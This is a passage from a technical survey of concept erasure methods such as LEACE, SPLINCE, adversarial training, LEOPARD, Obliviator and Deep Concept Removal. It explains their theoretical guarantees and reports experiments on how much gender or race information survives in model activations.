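
The theorem therefore uses a restricted family, $\mathcal{V}^\delta$, of *discretised* logistic models. Such a model draws a flat boundary through the activation space and assigns the concept probability $\delta$ on one side and $1-\delta$ on the other, with nothing in between. For a two-valued concept and a two-class linear output layer, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that

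$$I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(H \to C) < \varepsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(\hat{Y} \to C) < \varepsilon.$$

The proof uses the fact that a two-class output layer also divides the activation space with one flat boundary. A discretised model that predicts the concept from the answer can only assign one probability to each side of that boundary, so it is equivalent to a discretised model applied directly to the activations $H$. It therefore can't learn more about the concept from the answer than such a model could learn from $H$.

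A short calculation shows how much the restriction to $\mathcal{V}^\delta$ matters. Let $\delta$ be above one half, let $a$ be the accuracy of the most accurate linear threshold for predicting the concept, and let $m$ be the accuracy of always guessing the commoner value. Since the model is equally confident on every input, its loss depends only on how often it is right, and

$$I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(H \to C) = (a - m)\log\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

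The theorem therefore assumes that no linear threshold predicts the concept much better than chance. The four clusters violate this assumption, because a line that cuts off one corner predicts the concept correctly 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With $\delta = 0.9$, that is 0.79 bits.

Ravfogel and colleagues also state a version in terms of accuracy. Suppose that half of the examples have the concept and that no linear probe beats a constant guess by $\varepsilon$ or more. For any two-class linear output layer, compare how often it gives each answer with and without the concept. The absolute differences for the two answers add up to at most $4\varepsilon$. They are equal, so the gap in "yes" rates, as defined in the first section, is at most $2\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose the gap is $g$. Guessing the concept from the answer is then right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{g}{2}$.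 This guess is a linear threshold on the activations, so $g/2$ can't exceed the best probe's advantage. In the four-cluster example, the best advantage is 25 points and the gap is 50, the largest possible for that advantage.

The result holds even if the concept is spread unevenly among the task labels, but it depends on the concept's balance in the whole dataset. Suppose only 10% of examples have the concept, and the classifier answers "yes" for all of them and for 12% of the rest. Guessing the concept from the answer is right 89.2% of the time, which is worse than the 90% from always guessing "absent". The leakage doesn't show up in accuracy, even though the rates of "yes" answers are 88 percentage points apart. This can happen even when the mean activations with and without the concept are equal. Suppose an activation is 1 for every input with the concept, while for the rest it is 0 in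 88% of cases and 25/3 in the other 12%. Both means are 1, and answering "yes" when the activation is above 0.5 gives exactly these rates.

The premise is also hard to confirm with an ordinary probe, because a trained probe can score at chance even when some linear threshold does better. On the four clusters, logistic regression minimises log loss by learning zero weights, which gives 50% accuracy, although a threshold with 75% accuracy exists. Even where the bound applies, it limits only the overall gap in output rates.

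### Possible leakage and typical leakage

The constructions above show what an output layer could do. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues tested what happens in practice, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labeled by gender and profession. They took BERT's final activations for each biography, compressed them to 256 dimensions and used R-LACE to remove gender. Logistic probes trained on the result predicted gender with accuracy at most 2 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common gender.

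They then picked 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and fitted an ordinary two-class classifier for each pair. They used a second logistic model to predict gender from the classifier's answers on held-out biographies. For comparison, they trained other two-class output layers to leak gender. They trained these layers jointly with the gender predictor and let the two classes stand for whatever best revealed gender.

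The ordinary profession classifiers leaked little about the concept. The output layers built to leak it revealed more, though less than the original activations did. Ravfogel and colleagues infer that R-LACE's projection did not generalize perfectly to new data.

Output layers built to leak gender were tested with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classes, and it took 4 to 8 classes to recover gender almost completely. An output layer of this kind, followed by a gender predictor, is a small neural network with 4 to 8 hidden units, so the result shows that BERT's activations still contained gender in a nonlinear form, much as the GloVe vectors had. It doesn't show how much an ordinary multiclass profession classifier would leak, because the multiclass results cover only output layers that were free to ignore profession.

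Whether possible leakage actually occurs depends on the task. In the four-cluster example, if the task is to tell the right-hand corners from the left-hand ones, a well-trained output layer uses only $v_1$ and predicts "right" for half of the inputs with the concept and half of those without it. If the task is instead to recognise the corner $(1,1)$, an accurate output layer predicts "yes" for half of the inputs with the concept and none of the others. The activations are the same in both cases, but the task label is associated with the concept in the second, so training favours using whatever nonlinear traces remain.

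### Keeping or refitting the output layer

On Bias in Bios, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's final activations and compared keeping the old output layer with fitting a new one. For each profession, they compared men and women with that task label by measuring the gap in their *true positive rate*, the share of people in the profession whom the classifier assigns to it. They then took the root mean square of these gaps across professions.

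With the old output layer, erasure cut the gap within professions from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the output layer raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 15.8 points, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. Both output layers used the same guarded activations, so linear guardedness does not determine the gap.

*Null It Out* anticipated part of this problem, noting that gender could be linearly unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable among nurses, for example. It therefore trained each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, so that the projection would also remove directions that reveal gender within professions.

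Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that a gentler eraser often can't give a better refitted classifier. If two projections remove the same directions, linear output layers fitted after each one without regularisation give exactly the same predictions on every input, provided the training loss has a unique minimum. This applies to LEACE, Mean Projection and SAL (a related method from 2023), as long as each removes only the directions in which the group means differ.

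On the four-point dataset, Mean Projection produces $(v_1, 0)$ and LEACE produces $(v_1, v_1)$. Giving $v_1$ a weight of 3 in the first case yields the same score as giving each copy a weight of 1.5 in the second. More generally, an invertible linear map converts one eraser's activations into the other's, and the output layer can absorb that map into its weights. It can therefore compute the same scores after either eraser, so training arrives at the same predictions.

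Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises large weights. If the penalty is on squared weights, the single weight of 3 adds 9 to it, while the two weights of 1.5 together add 4.5, so training will shrink the single weight more than the pair. The choice of eraser also matters when the old output layer stays in place, because that layer's weights can't adapt.

For these situations, Holsteg and colleagues designed SPLINCE (also called SPLICE). It removes the same directions as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. If $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariances of the activations with the concept and with the label, the projection $P$ must satisfy

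$$P\,\Sigma_C = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\,\Sigma_Y = \Sigma_Y.$$

SPLINCE uses the projection that changes the activations least while meeting both conditions. Suppose that in the four-point dataset the label's covariance with the two activations is $(1,2)$. SPLINCE then turns $(v_1, v_2)$ into $(v_1, 2v_1)$, which removes the part related to the concept and leaves the covariance with the label unchanged. No such projection exists if the label and the concept affect the activations in the same direction.

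Holsteg and colleagues tested this by training BERT to recognise professors in datasets where profession and gender were associated to varying degrees. In the strongest case, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the label covariance there and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. On test data without the association, and with a regularised output layer, SPLINCE gave higher overall and worst-group accuracy than the other two as the association grew stronger. The advantage disappeared when they made the regularisation very weak, as the theorem predicts.

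On the full dataset of 28 professions, the choice of eraser made less difference. The table gives the gaps in true positive rates from both papers, in percentage points. The figures are not directly comparable because Belrose and colleagues used pretrained BERT without further training, while Holsteg and colleagues first trained it on the task.

| Source | Eraser | Gap before erasure | Gap with old output layer | Gap after refitting |
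|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | LEACE | 19.8 | 8.4 | 15.8 |
| Holsteg and colleagues | SAL | 14.2 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Holsteg and colleagues | LEACE | 14.2 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Holsteg and colleagues | SPLINCE | 14.2 | 12.4 | 13.3 |

In the 2025 results, every eraser left at least 85% of the original gap, with or without refitting. A classifier can therefore still be much better at recognising a job for one gender than for the other, even after an eraser has removed every linear trace of gender from its penultimate layer.

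Results for language models look better, but the test was easier to pass. Holsteg and colleagues applied the erasers to the last layer of three of Meta's Llama models and kept the output layer, which scores every possible next word. They gave the models openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on how stereotypically male the profession was. In Llama 2 7B, each one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before erasure and by 0.79 to 0.85 afterward, depending on the eraser. A factor of 1 would mean no effect. Professions that are male or female by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", should still affect the pronoun. The factor for this legitimate cue fell from 15.7 to 5.9 with SAL and 12.1 with LEACE, but rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE.

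Linear guardedness nearly guarantees the drop in the stereotype factor. The log-odds of "he" over "she" are the difference between two class scores, so they are a linear function of the last layer's activations. Once an eraser has removed all covariance between those activations and the stereotype score, a linear regression of the log-odds on that score should show almost no relationship, apart from errors that arise when the projection is applied to new professions. The same regression would also show no relationship in the four-cluster example, even though the answers there always reveal the concept.

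## Can a penalty during training, or a nonlinear eraser, remove the concept completely?

Nobody has shown that either method removes a concept completely on real data. In experiments with text classifiers, adversarial training left traces of the concept that a new probe could detect, even though the adversary did no better than chance. Recent nonlinear erasers bring probes close to chance, but the newest still leaves some dependence between the activations and the concept, which can be detected with a large enough sample. When the task label and the concept are associated, full removal also limits how much information the activations can contain about the label.

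### How adversarial training removes a concept

Adversarial training adjusts three sets of weights: the encoder $h$, the output layer $f$ and an adversary $a$, which predicts the concept from $h(x)$. If $L$ is the log loss, $y$ the task label and $c$ the concept value, the objective, averaged over the training examples, is

$$\min_{h,\,f}\;\max_{a}\;\; L\big(f(h(x)),\,y\big)\;-\;\lambda\, L\big(a(h(x)),\,c\big).$$

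The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising over $a$ means making the adversary as accurate as possible. The output layer affects only the first term, so it learns the task. The encoder affects both terms, so it minimises the task loss and maximises the adversary's loss, with the penalty weight $\lambda$ setting the balance between them.

Ordinary training software minimises one quantity, whereas here the encoder and the adversary pull the same loss in opposite directions. *Gradient reversal*, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, solves this with an extra layer between $h(x)$ and the adversary. The layer has no weights of its own. Each training step goes as follows:

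1. The encoder computes $h(x)$. The output layer receives it directly, and the reversal layer passes it to the adversary unchanged.
2. The adversary predicts the concept, and the gradient of its loss updates its weights in the usual direction, so its predictions improve.
3. The same gradient then travels back towards the encoder. On the way, the reversal layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$.
4. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the gradient from the task and takes one step, which tends to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's.

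For example, suppose the layer has one activation, $v = 0.5$, and the adversary gives the concept a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2v})$, or 0.73. If the concept is present, the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to $v$ is $2(0.73 - 1)$, about $-0.54$. Gradient descent on this loss would raise $v$ and make the concept easier to detect. Reversing the gradient with $\lambda = 1$ gives the encoder $+0.54$ instead, which lowers $v$. With $\lambda = 3$ the encoder's reversed gradient is three times as large, while the adversary's own update stays the same. With $\lambda = 0$ the adversary has no effect on the encoder and is only a probe.

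In principle, this penalty could target full independence between $C$ and $H$. If the adversary always predicted the concept as well as possible, its loss would equal the uncertainty about $C$ that remains once $H$ is known. The encoder would then minimise the task loss plus $\lambda\, I(C;H)$, up to a constant. Even so, some dependence may remain, because near independence, mutual information grows with the square of the dependence, while the gain on the task can grow in proportion to it. Keeping a small amount of dependence can therefore lower the total loss at any finite $\lambda$.

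### Why a defeated adversary is weak evidence

Real adversaries are far from ideal. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on two collections of tweets. One had 166,000 training tweets with a race label that earlier researchers had inferred from location and wording, so it is really a dialect label. The other had 160,000 training tweets labeled with the author's gender and age group. The task was to predict either the sentiment of an emoji removed from the tweet or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time for both the task label and the concept.

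After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe, which they call an attacker, on its activations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and saw the same tweets. In the sentiment experiment, after 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race was 49.0%. The attacker's was 56.0%. The other pairs of task and concept showed the same pattern, with adversaries near 50% and attackers well above it:

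| Task | Concept | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut the attacker's advantage over guessing by 59% for race in the sentiment task, but by only 16% for gender.

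The attacker was no larger than the adversary, but it trained on activations that no longer changed. While the adversary trains, the activations change after every step, in ways that defeat its current weights. The adversary can therefore be at chance because the encoder has just moved the concept into a form those weights don't yet handle. In the extreme case, the encoder reverses the sign of the feature that carries the concept. The adversary is then wrong on every example and has a very high loss, but flipping its answers recovers the concept perfectly. A new probe has time to learn whatever form the concept had when training stopped.

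Memorisation of the training tweets doesn't explain the gap, because attackers could still detect the concept in those tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training set and tested them on the rest, accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%. For race in the sentiment task, an attacker also reached 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen. Rare words may be part of the cause. Tweets whose race label the attackers consistently predicted correctly contained rarer words than tweets that only half the attackers got right, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words received too few updates for the penalty to remove their link to one group.

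Strengthening the adversary helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once cut the race attacker's accuracy in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network no longer learned the task. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 also reduced sentiment accuracy to chance. Enlarging the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 reduced leakage in some settings and increased it in others.

Elazar and Goldberg also skewed the data so that, for instance, one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. In the race and sentiment version, adversarial training cut the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, while task accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. This task accuracy is evidence that the removal was incomplete. By Zhao and Gordon's bound from the second section, a classifier whose output rates are equal for both groups must get at least 30% of such tweets wrong. If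 the test tweets had the same 80/20 skew, an accuracy of 76.8% requires the two groups' output rates to differ by almost 14 percentage points.

### A probe can learn the task instead of the concept

An attacker's success shows that the concept is present in the activations, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the output layer may not use it. They also argue that probes are a poor guide for removal. They count removal as successful only if it removes every feature that changes when only the concept changes, and no others. INLP and adversarial training can't identify those features directly, so they remove whatever a probe uses. When the concept is associated with the task label, the probe may use task features too.

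This is unsurprising if task features make the probe more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove in 2022 that it can happen even when they don't. Consider a layer with a task feature $t$, which the concept doesn't affect, and a concept feature $g$:

| $t$ | $g$ | Concept | Distance from boundary, using $g$ only | Distance from boundary, using $t+g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | present | 1 | 1.41 |
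| −1 | 3 | present | 3 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | absent | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | −3 | absent | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of $g$ predicts the concept without error, so the probe doesn't need $t$. But at the two points closest to the boundary, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, $t$ also matches the concept. Weighting $t$ and $g$ equally moves both points further from the boundary and widens the margin, which is the distance to the nearest point, from 1 to 1.41. When a linear boundary can separate the data, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin if training continues long enough, so the probe will use $t$ as much as $g$.

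Now apply INLP, which removes the probe's direction, here $(1,1)$. Each vector $(t,g)$ becomes

$$\left(\frac{t-g}{2},\; \frac{g-t}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the old output layer predicted the task label from the sign of the first activation. That activation used to be $t$, so the layer ignored the concept. It is now $(t-g)/2$, so the concept feature affects the score as strongly as the task feature does. The output layer also can't distinguish $(1,1)$ from $(-1,-1)$ now, because both have become $(0,0)$. A second probe can still predict the concept better than chance, and removing its direction leaves only zeros. Under the assumptions of the theorem for INLP, the first projection damages the task features, later projections can't repair that damage, and enough projections can destroy all the information in the layer.

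The theorem for adversarial training uses the same geometry with the features' roles exchanged. Let the points $(t,g)$ be $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ for one task label and $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$ for the other, with the concept present when $g$ is positive. The encoder must reduce each point to one number. Both $t$ and $(t+g)/\sqrt2$ classify the task perfectly, and an adversary that predicts the concept from the number's sign is right half the time with either encoder. But $(t+g)/\sqrt2$ has a margin of 1.41, compared with 1 for $t$, so training for a wide margin favours the encoder that uses the concept feature.

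In this example, no probe of any kind could detect that the second encoder uses the concept. On the example's data, the encoder outputs only $1.41$ and $-1.41$, and each occurs equally often with and without the concept. Yet changing the concept feature of $(1,1)$ from 1 to −1 changes the output from 1.41 to 0. As with the XOR classifier in the second section, the concept influences the output even though the two are statistically independent. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an encoder that uses the concept can have a larger task margin than one that doesn't, with the same adversary accuracy. With further assumptions, it also has the lower combined loss, so training favors it.

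### How far the theorems carry

These proofs assume that separate activations hold the task features and the concept features, that the probes are linear, that training maximises the margin, and that the encoder is frozen except, in the adversarial case, for one added linear layer. The most important condition is that the task features alone can separate the concept's values among the points closest to the boundary of a probe that uses only concept features. Kumar and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the concept feature is a single number. A dataset that contained points like $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ alongside $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ would violate it, and the probe would use only $g$.

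The failure also depends on the eraser. In the first four-point example, the group means are $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, so Mean Projection removes $g$ and leaves $t$ intact. LEACE changes the second activation to $-t$ and leaves the first unchanged. An output layer that uses only the first activation would still work perfectly after either eraser.

To find out whether the problems occur without these assumptions, Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and on a simpler encoder for synthetic text. The tasks and concepts were:

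- whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "nobody" as the concept;
- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept;
- the sentiment of a tweet, with the author's race as the concept;
- whether a synthetic sentence contains a number word, with sentence length as the concept.

They varied how often the concept and task label agreed, from 50% of examples (no association) to 100%.

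The INLP experiments started from a clean classifier, trained only on examples with the same concept value. This classifier had no reason to use the concept, so a good eraser should leave its predictions unchanged. On the synthetic sentences, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50% at every level of association. On the contradiction task, it did so at every level except where there was no association. On both tweet tasks, accuracy fell below 60% wherever there was an association.

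Stopping early also left the classifier more sensitive to sentence length than it had been originally. When the concept and label agreed on 80% of the synthetic sentences, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Editing the concept was possible only for the synthetic text. For the other datasets, Kumar and colleagues used a *spuriousness score*:

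$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on minority examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on minority examples}}\,\right|.$$

Minority examples go against the association, such as contradictions without a negation word. A classifier that gets 60% of them right when a clean one gets 80% has a spuriousness score of 0.25. On the synthetic sentences, this score correlated with the effect of editing the concept at 0.83.

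Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets. On the synthetic sentences, the score was zero after ordinary training and higher after adversarial training. In another test, adversarial training made a clean classifier rely on the concept. These results cover two methods, and Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that other probe-based methods fail in the same way.

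Part of the conflict with Elazar and Goldberg comes from different definitions of success. Suppose the task label and concept agree on 80% of examples, and an eraser removes every concept feature while leaving the task features untouched. A probe can still predict the concept with 80% accuracy by predicting the task label. Kumar and colleagues would call this a success, while Elazar and Goldberg would call it leakage. Conversely, even with a perfect probe, an eraser that makes the representation independent of the concept has to alter a clean classifier whenever the concept and label are associated. As with the chest tubes in the second section, it can equalise the concept groups' average scores overall only by making them differ among examples with the same task label.

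### Erasers that compare whole distributions

Since 2025, several post-hoc erasers have replaced the adversary with a direct measure of dependence between the representation and the concept. There is then no adversary to retrain as the encoder changes, and the measure captures more than differences between group means.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the activation distributions with and without the concept. Their method, LEOPARD, uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

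$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(u,u')] + E[k(v,v')] - 2E[k(u,v)], \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are activations of two random examples with the concept, $v$ and $v'$ are activations of two without it, and $k$ measures similarity. If the two groups have the same distribution, activations are as similar between groups as within them, so MMD is zero. With this choice of $k$, MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

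The four clusters from the previous section, which LEACE leaves unchanged, show the difference from linear methods. With $\sigma^2 = 2$, the average similarity is 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.40. Keeping only $v_1$ reduces it to zero, since $v_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often in both groups. This doesn't affect the accuracy of a classifier that separates left from right, but it lowers the accuracy of one that recognises the corner $(1,1)$ from 100% to 75%.

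LEOPARD searches for a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions while making the MMD small. In the better of its two versions, an orthogonal form of LEACE first removes the linear traces. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it on BERT's 768-dimensional activations for the Bias in Bios biographies. Before erasure, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and a new classifier predicted profession with 80.0%. With 150 dimensions left, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. With 50 left, both were 54.1%. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.5%. On tweets, LEOPARD cut the accuracy of race prediction from 88.0% to 57.2%, against 50% for guessing, and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%.

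The profession classifier's outputs still differed by gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared how often the classifier assigned men and women to each profession. With 50 dimensions left, the absolute differences added up to 0.29, down from 0.57 before erasure. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is half of 0.29, or about 0.145. By the inequality in the second section, the distance between the activations of men and women must have been at least that large. This was not obvious from the probe's accuracy, which was only 0.6 points above guessing.

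Obliviator uses a kernel measure of dependence called the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC. For $n$ examples, let the matrix $K$ hold the similarity between every pair of activation vectors, let $L$ hold the similarity between their concept values, and let $J$ be a matrix that subtracts averages. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(K J L J).$$

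HSIC is large when examples with similar activations tend to have the same concept value. If similarity is measured by the inner product, HSIC adds up squared covariances and is zero exactly when the activations are linearly guarded. With Gaussian similarities, HSIC for the whole population is zero only when the activations and the concept are fully independent.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* why some earlier kernel erasers left the concept recoverable. Those methods map the activations to nonlinear features and then erase the concept linearly among those features, so a probe that is nonlinear in the same features can still recover it. Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small network to lower the activations' HSIC with the concept while keeping their HSIC high with the original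 activations and, if the user supplies it, the task label. It then finds nonlinear features of the result that align with the useful information but have no covariance with the concept, and passes them to the next round. This gradual process gives the user a series of compromises between removing the concept and preserving accuracy.

Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator until nonlinear probes were close to chance on all three of their datasets. On fine-tuned BERT, the best competing methods still left probes 12 to 14 points above chance. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, profession accuracy fell only a little on activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, but more on BERT's. Akbari and colleagues conclude that such a loss can come from how a particular model mixes two kinds of information, and not necessarily from a link between them in the world.

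### Reconstruction as a safeguard

Simai and colleagues use HSIC too, but they preserve useful information differently. An encoder $e$ turns the activations $H$ into a code $Z = e(H)$. A decoder $d$ then receives both the code and the true concept value and tries to rebuild $H$. Training minimises

$$E\,\lVert H - d(Z, C)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,C).$$

The decoder gets the concept separately, so the code $Z$ doesn't need to carry it, but $Z$ must carry everything else for the reconstruction to be good. Downstream classifiers receive only $Z$.

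The guarantee is for the ideal case in which $Z$ is independent of $C$ and the reconstruction is perfect. Write $\mathrm{Ent}$ for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and treat the activations as discrete. Since $Z$ is a function of $H$, independence gives

$$I(H;Z) = I(H;Z \mid C) = \mathrm{Ent}(H \mid C) - \mathrm{Ent}(H \mid Z, C).$$

If reconstruction is perfect, the last term is zero, and no code independent of the concept can retain more information about the activations. Simai and colleagues don't claim that training reaches this ideal.

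On Bias in Bios, their code kept much more profession information than other methods at a similar level of gender leakage. All figures below are for BERT activations without fine-tuning:

| Eraser | Measured by | Gender accuracy of probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9% | 65.5% |
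| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues, who developed a competing method but applied the same protocol to every method. They reported only the best of five training runs, which may overstate how well all the methods perform. The two papers also used different probes, so small differences in leakage between the papers mean little.

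Probes with near-chance accuracy again missed some remaining information about race. On the tweet-mention task, where guessing would identify race about 50% of the time, one neural network reached 52.9% on the new code, while a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. Simai and colleagues also compared HSIC on held-out tweets with its value after randomly shuffling the race labels. None of 20 tests detected a dependence with 1,000 tweets per test, but 13 of 20 did with 5,000, when about one false alarm would be expected. The erasure was substantial, reducing HSIC by a factor of at least 84, but incomplete.

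### What complete erasure must cost

Information theory limits what any eraser can keep. If $Z$ is independent of the concept,

$$I(Y;Z) \;\le\; I\big((Y,C);Z\big) \;=\; I(C;Z) + I(Y;Z \mid C) \;=\; I(Y;Z \mid C) \;\le\; \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid C).$$

The erased activations can therefore carry at most as much information about the task label as remains unknown once the concept is known. If the task has two equally common labels and the label matches the concept 80% of the time, this limit is 0.72 bits out of 1. At 95% agreement it is 0.29 bits. At 100% it is zero, so removing the concept completely also removes all information about the task label.

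This limit can't explain most of the accuracy lost on Bias in Bios. A two-valued concept carries at most one bit, so erasing gender need not remove more than one bit of information about the 28 professions. Much of the accuracy Obliviator lost without labels was avoidable, since the autoencoder's profession accuracy was 18 points higher at about the same gender leakage.

Simai and colleagues' guarantee has a related restriction. It assumes that the activations combine the concept with a second factor that is independent of it and contains everything worth keeping. If gender affects which professions people enter, profession can't belong entirely to that second factor. Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by generating artificial data from three numbers and making the concept depend on the first to varying degrees. Probes for the concept stayed near chance at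 every degree of dependence. The code preserved the other two numbers almost perfectly but lost more of the first as the dependence grew.

Even when the assumption holds, independence and perfect reconstruction don't guarantee a useful code. Suppose the second factor $U$ and the concept $C$ are both fair coin tosses with values $\pm1$. The code $Z = UC$ is independent of the concept, and a decoder given $C$ can recover $U$ exactly. But this is the XOR example again, so the code is useless to anyone who doesn't know $C$. For a separate result about changing the concept on purpose, Simai and colleagues exclude such codes by assuming that no rearrangement of the second factor's values leaves its distribution unchanged. A fair coin violates this assumption, but a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time satisfies it.

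The association in the data also affects practical erasers. Akbari and colleagues skewed a set of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. For the same amount of erasure, Obliviator then lost more sentiment accuracy than it did without the skew. They attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC, but even a perfect estimate would not avoid the loss on tweets with that skew, because Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to any classifier whose output rates are equal for both groups.

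## Is it enough to apply the penalty at the penultimate layer alone?

Penalising the penultimate layer alone is sometimes enough. If the penalty made that layer's activations fully independent of the concept, penalising earlier layers too would not strengthen the guarantee about output rates. Practical penalties don't achieve full independence, so the choice of layers can matter. In 2023, Klochkov and colleagues trained three small networks on striped digits with a linear penalty at the penultimate layer. Two reached up to 98% accuracy on plain digits, but the third reached only 84%. Adding a penalty at the third network's widest middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98%. The experiments don't establish why this helped.

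### A penalty on the length of a weight vector

The method starts from the *concept activation vector*, the weight vector of a linear probe that separates activations with the concept from activations without it. Kim and colleagues introduced it to interpret networks and used it to measure how a class score changes when the activations move slightly in its direction. Klochkov and colleagues use its length to measure how much of the concept a layer contains.

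Let $h_k(x)$ be the activations of layer $k$, and let the concept dataset have $N$ examples $x_i$ with concept labels $c_i$, half of them 1 and half 0. The vector for layer $k$ is the solution of a regularised logistic regression:

$$v_k = \arg\min_v\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\!\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-v^\top h_k(x_i)}},\; c_i\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

Here $L$ is the log loss and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the regression discourages large weights. (In the previous section $\lambda$ was the weight of the whole penalty, a role that $\gamma$ has here.) The network then minimises

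$$L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{k \in K} \lVert v_k \rVert^2,$$

where $K$ is the set of penalised layers. With only the penultimate layer in $K$, this is an ordinary single-layer penalty. With several layers, Klochkov and colleagues call the method Deep Concept Removal.

The squared length of $v_k$ is a heuristic measure, but it is zero exactly when the layer's activations are linearly guarded. This follows from the gradient argument in the third section, which the regularisation doesn't affect. So even reducing the squared length to zero removes only linear traces of the concept, and only on the concept dataset.

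A network can also lower the penalty without removing the concept. Suppose one activation is $+1$ with the concept and $-1$ without it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the squared length of the probe's weight vector is about 2.67. If the network makes the activation ten times larger, the probe needs a much smaller weight, and the squared length falls to about 0.28. The concept is as easy to read as before, and the outputs stay the same if the next layer's weights on that activation are divided by ten. Klochkov and colleagues prevent this by putting batch normalisation on each penalised layer, which rescales every activation to a standard spread within each batch of examples.

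Training also requires the gradient of the squared length, which depends on how $v_k$ moves when the encoder's weights change. With an ordinary adversarial penalty, the gradient can treat the probe as fixed, because the penalty is the probe's own loss, and a small movement of $v_k$ from its optimum doesn't change that loss. The length of $v_k$ does change, so Klochkov and colleagues work out its movement by *implicit differentiation*. The regression's gradient must stay at zero as the encoder changes, and this condition determines how $v_k$ responds. Solving it exactly involves a matrix with one row and one column per activation, or 640 billion entries for a layer of 800,000 activations. An algebraic identity replaces this with a much smaller matrix, whose size depends on the number of examples. In practice, they give the probe a few gradient updates at each step instead of refitting it fully,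 and use the result as an approximation.

### Three networks and a contraction

The three networks, M3, M5 and M7, use filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and have ten, five and four convolutional layers, respectively. They were trained on the striped digits from the first section, with striped and plain digits as the concept dataset, and tested on digits without stripes. All runs also included a reconstruction loss, which measured how well a small decoder rebuilt the image from the representation.

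With the penalty at the penultimate layer only, M3 consistently reached 98% accuracy on plain digits and M5 reached about 97%. Ordinary training and testing on plain digits gives about 99%. M7 reached 96% early on but then got worse as training continued. Stopping M7 at the right moment would have required plain digits for validation.

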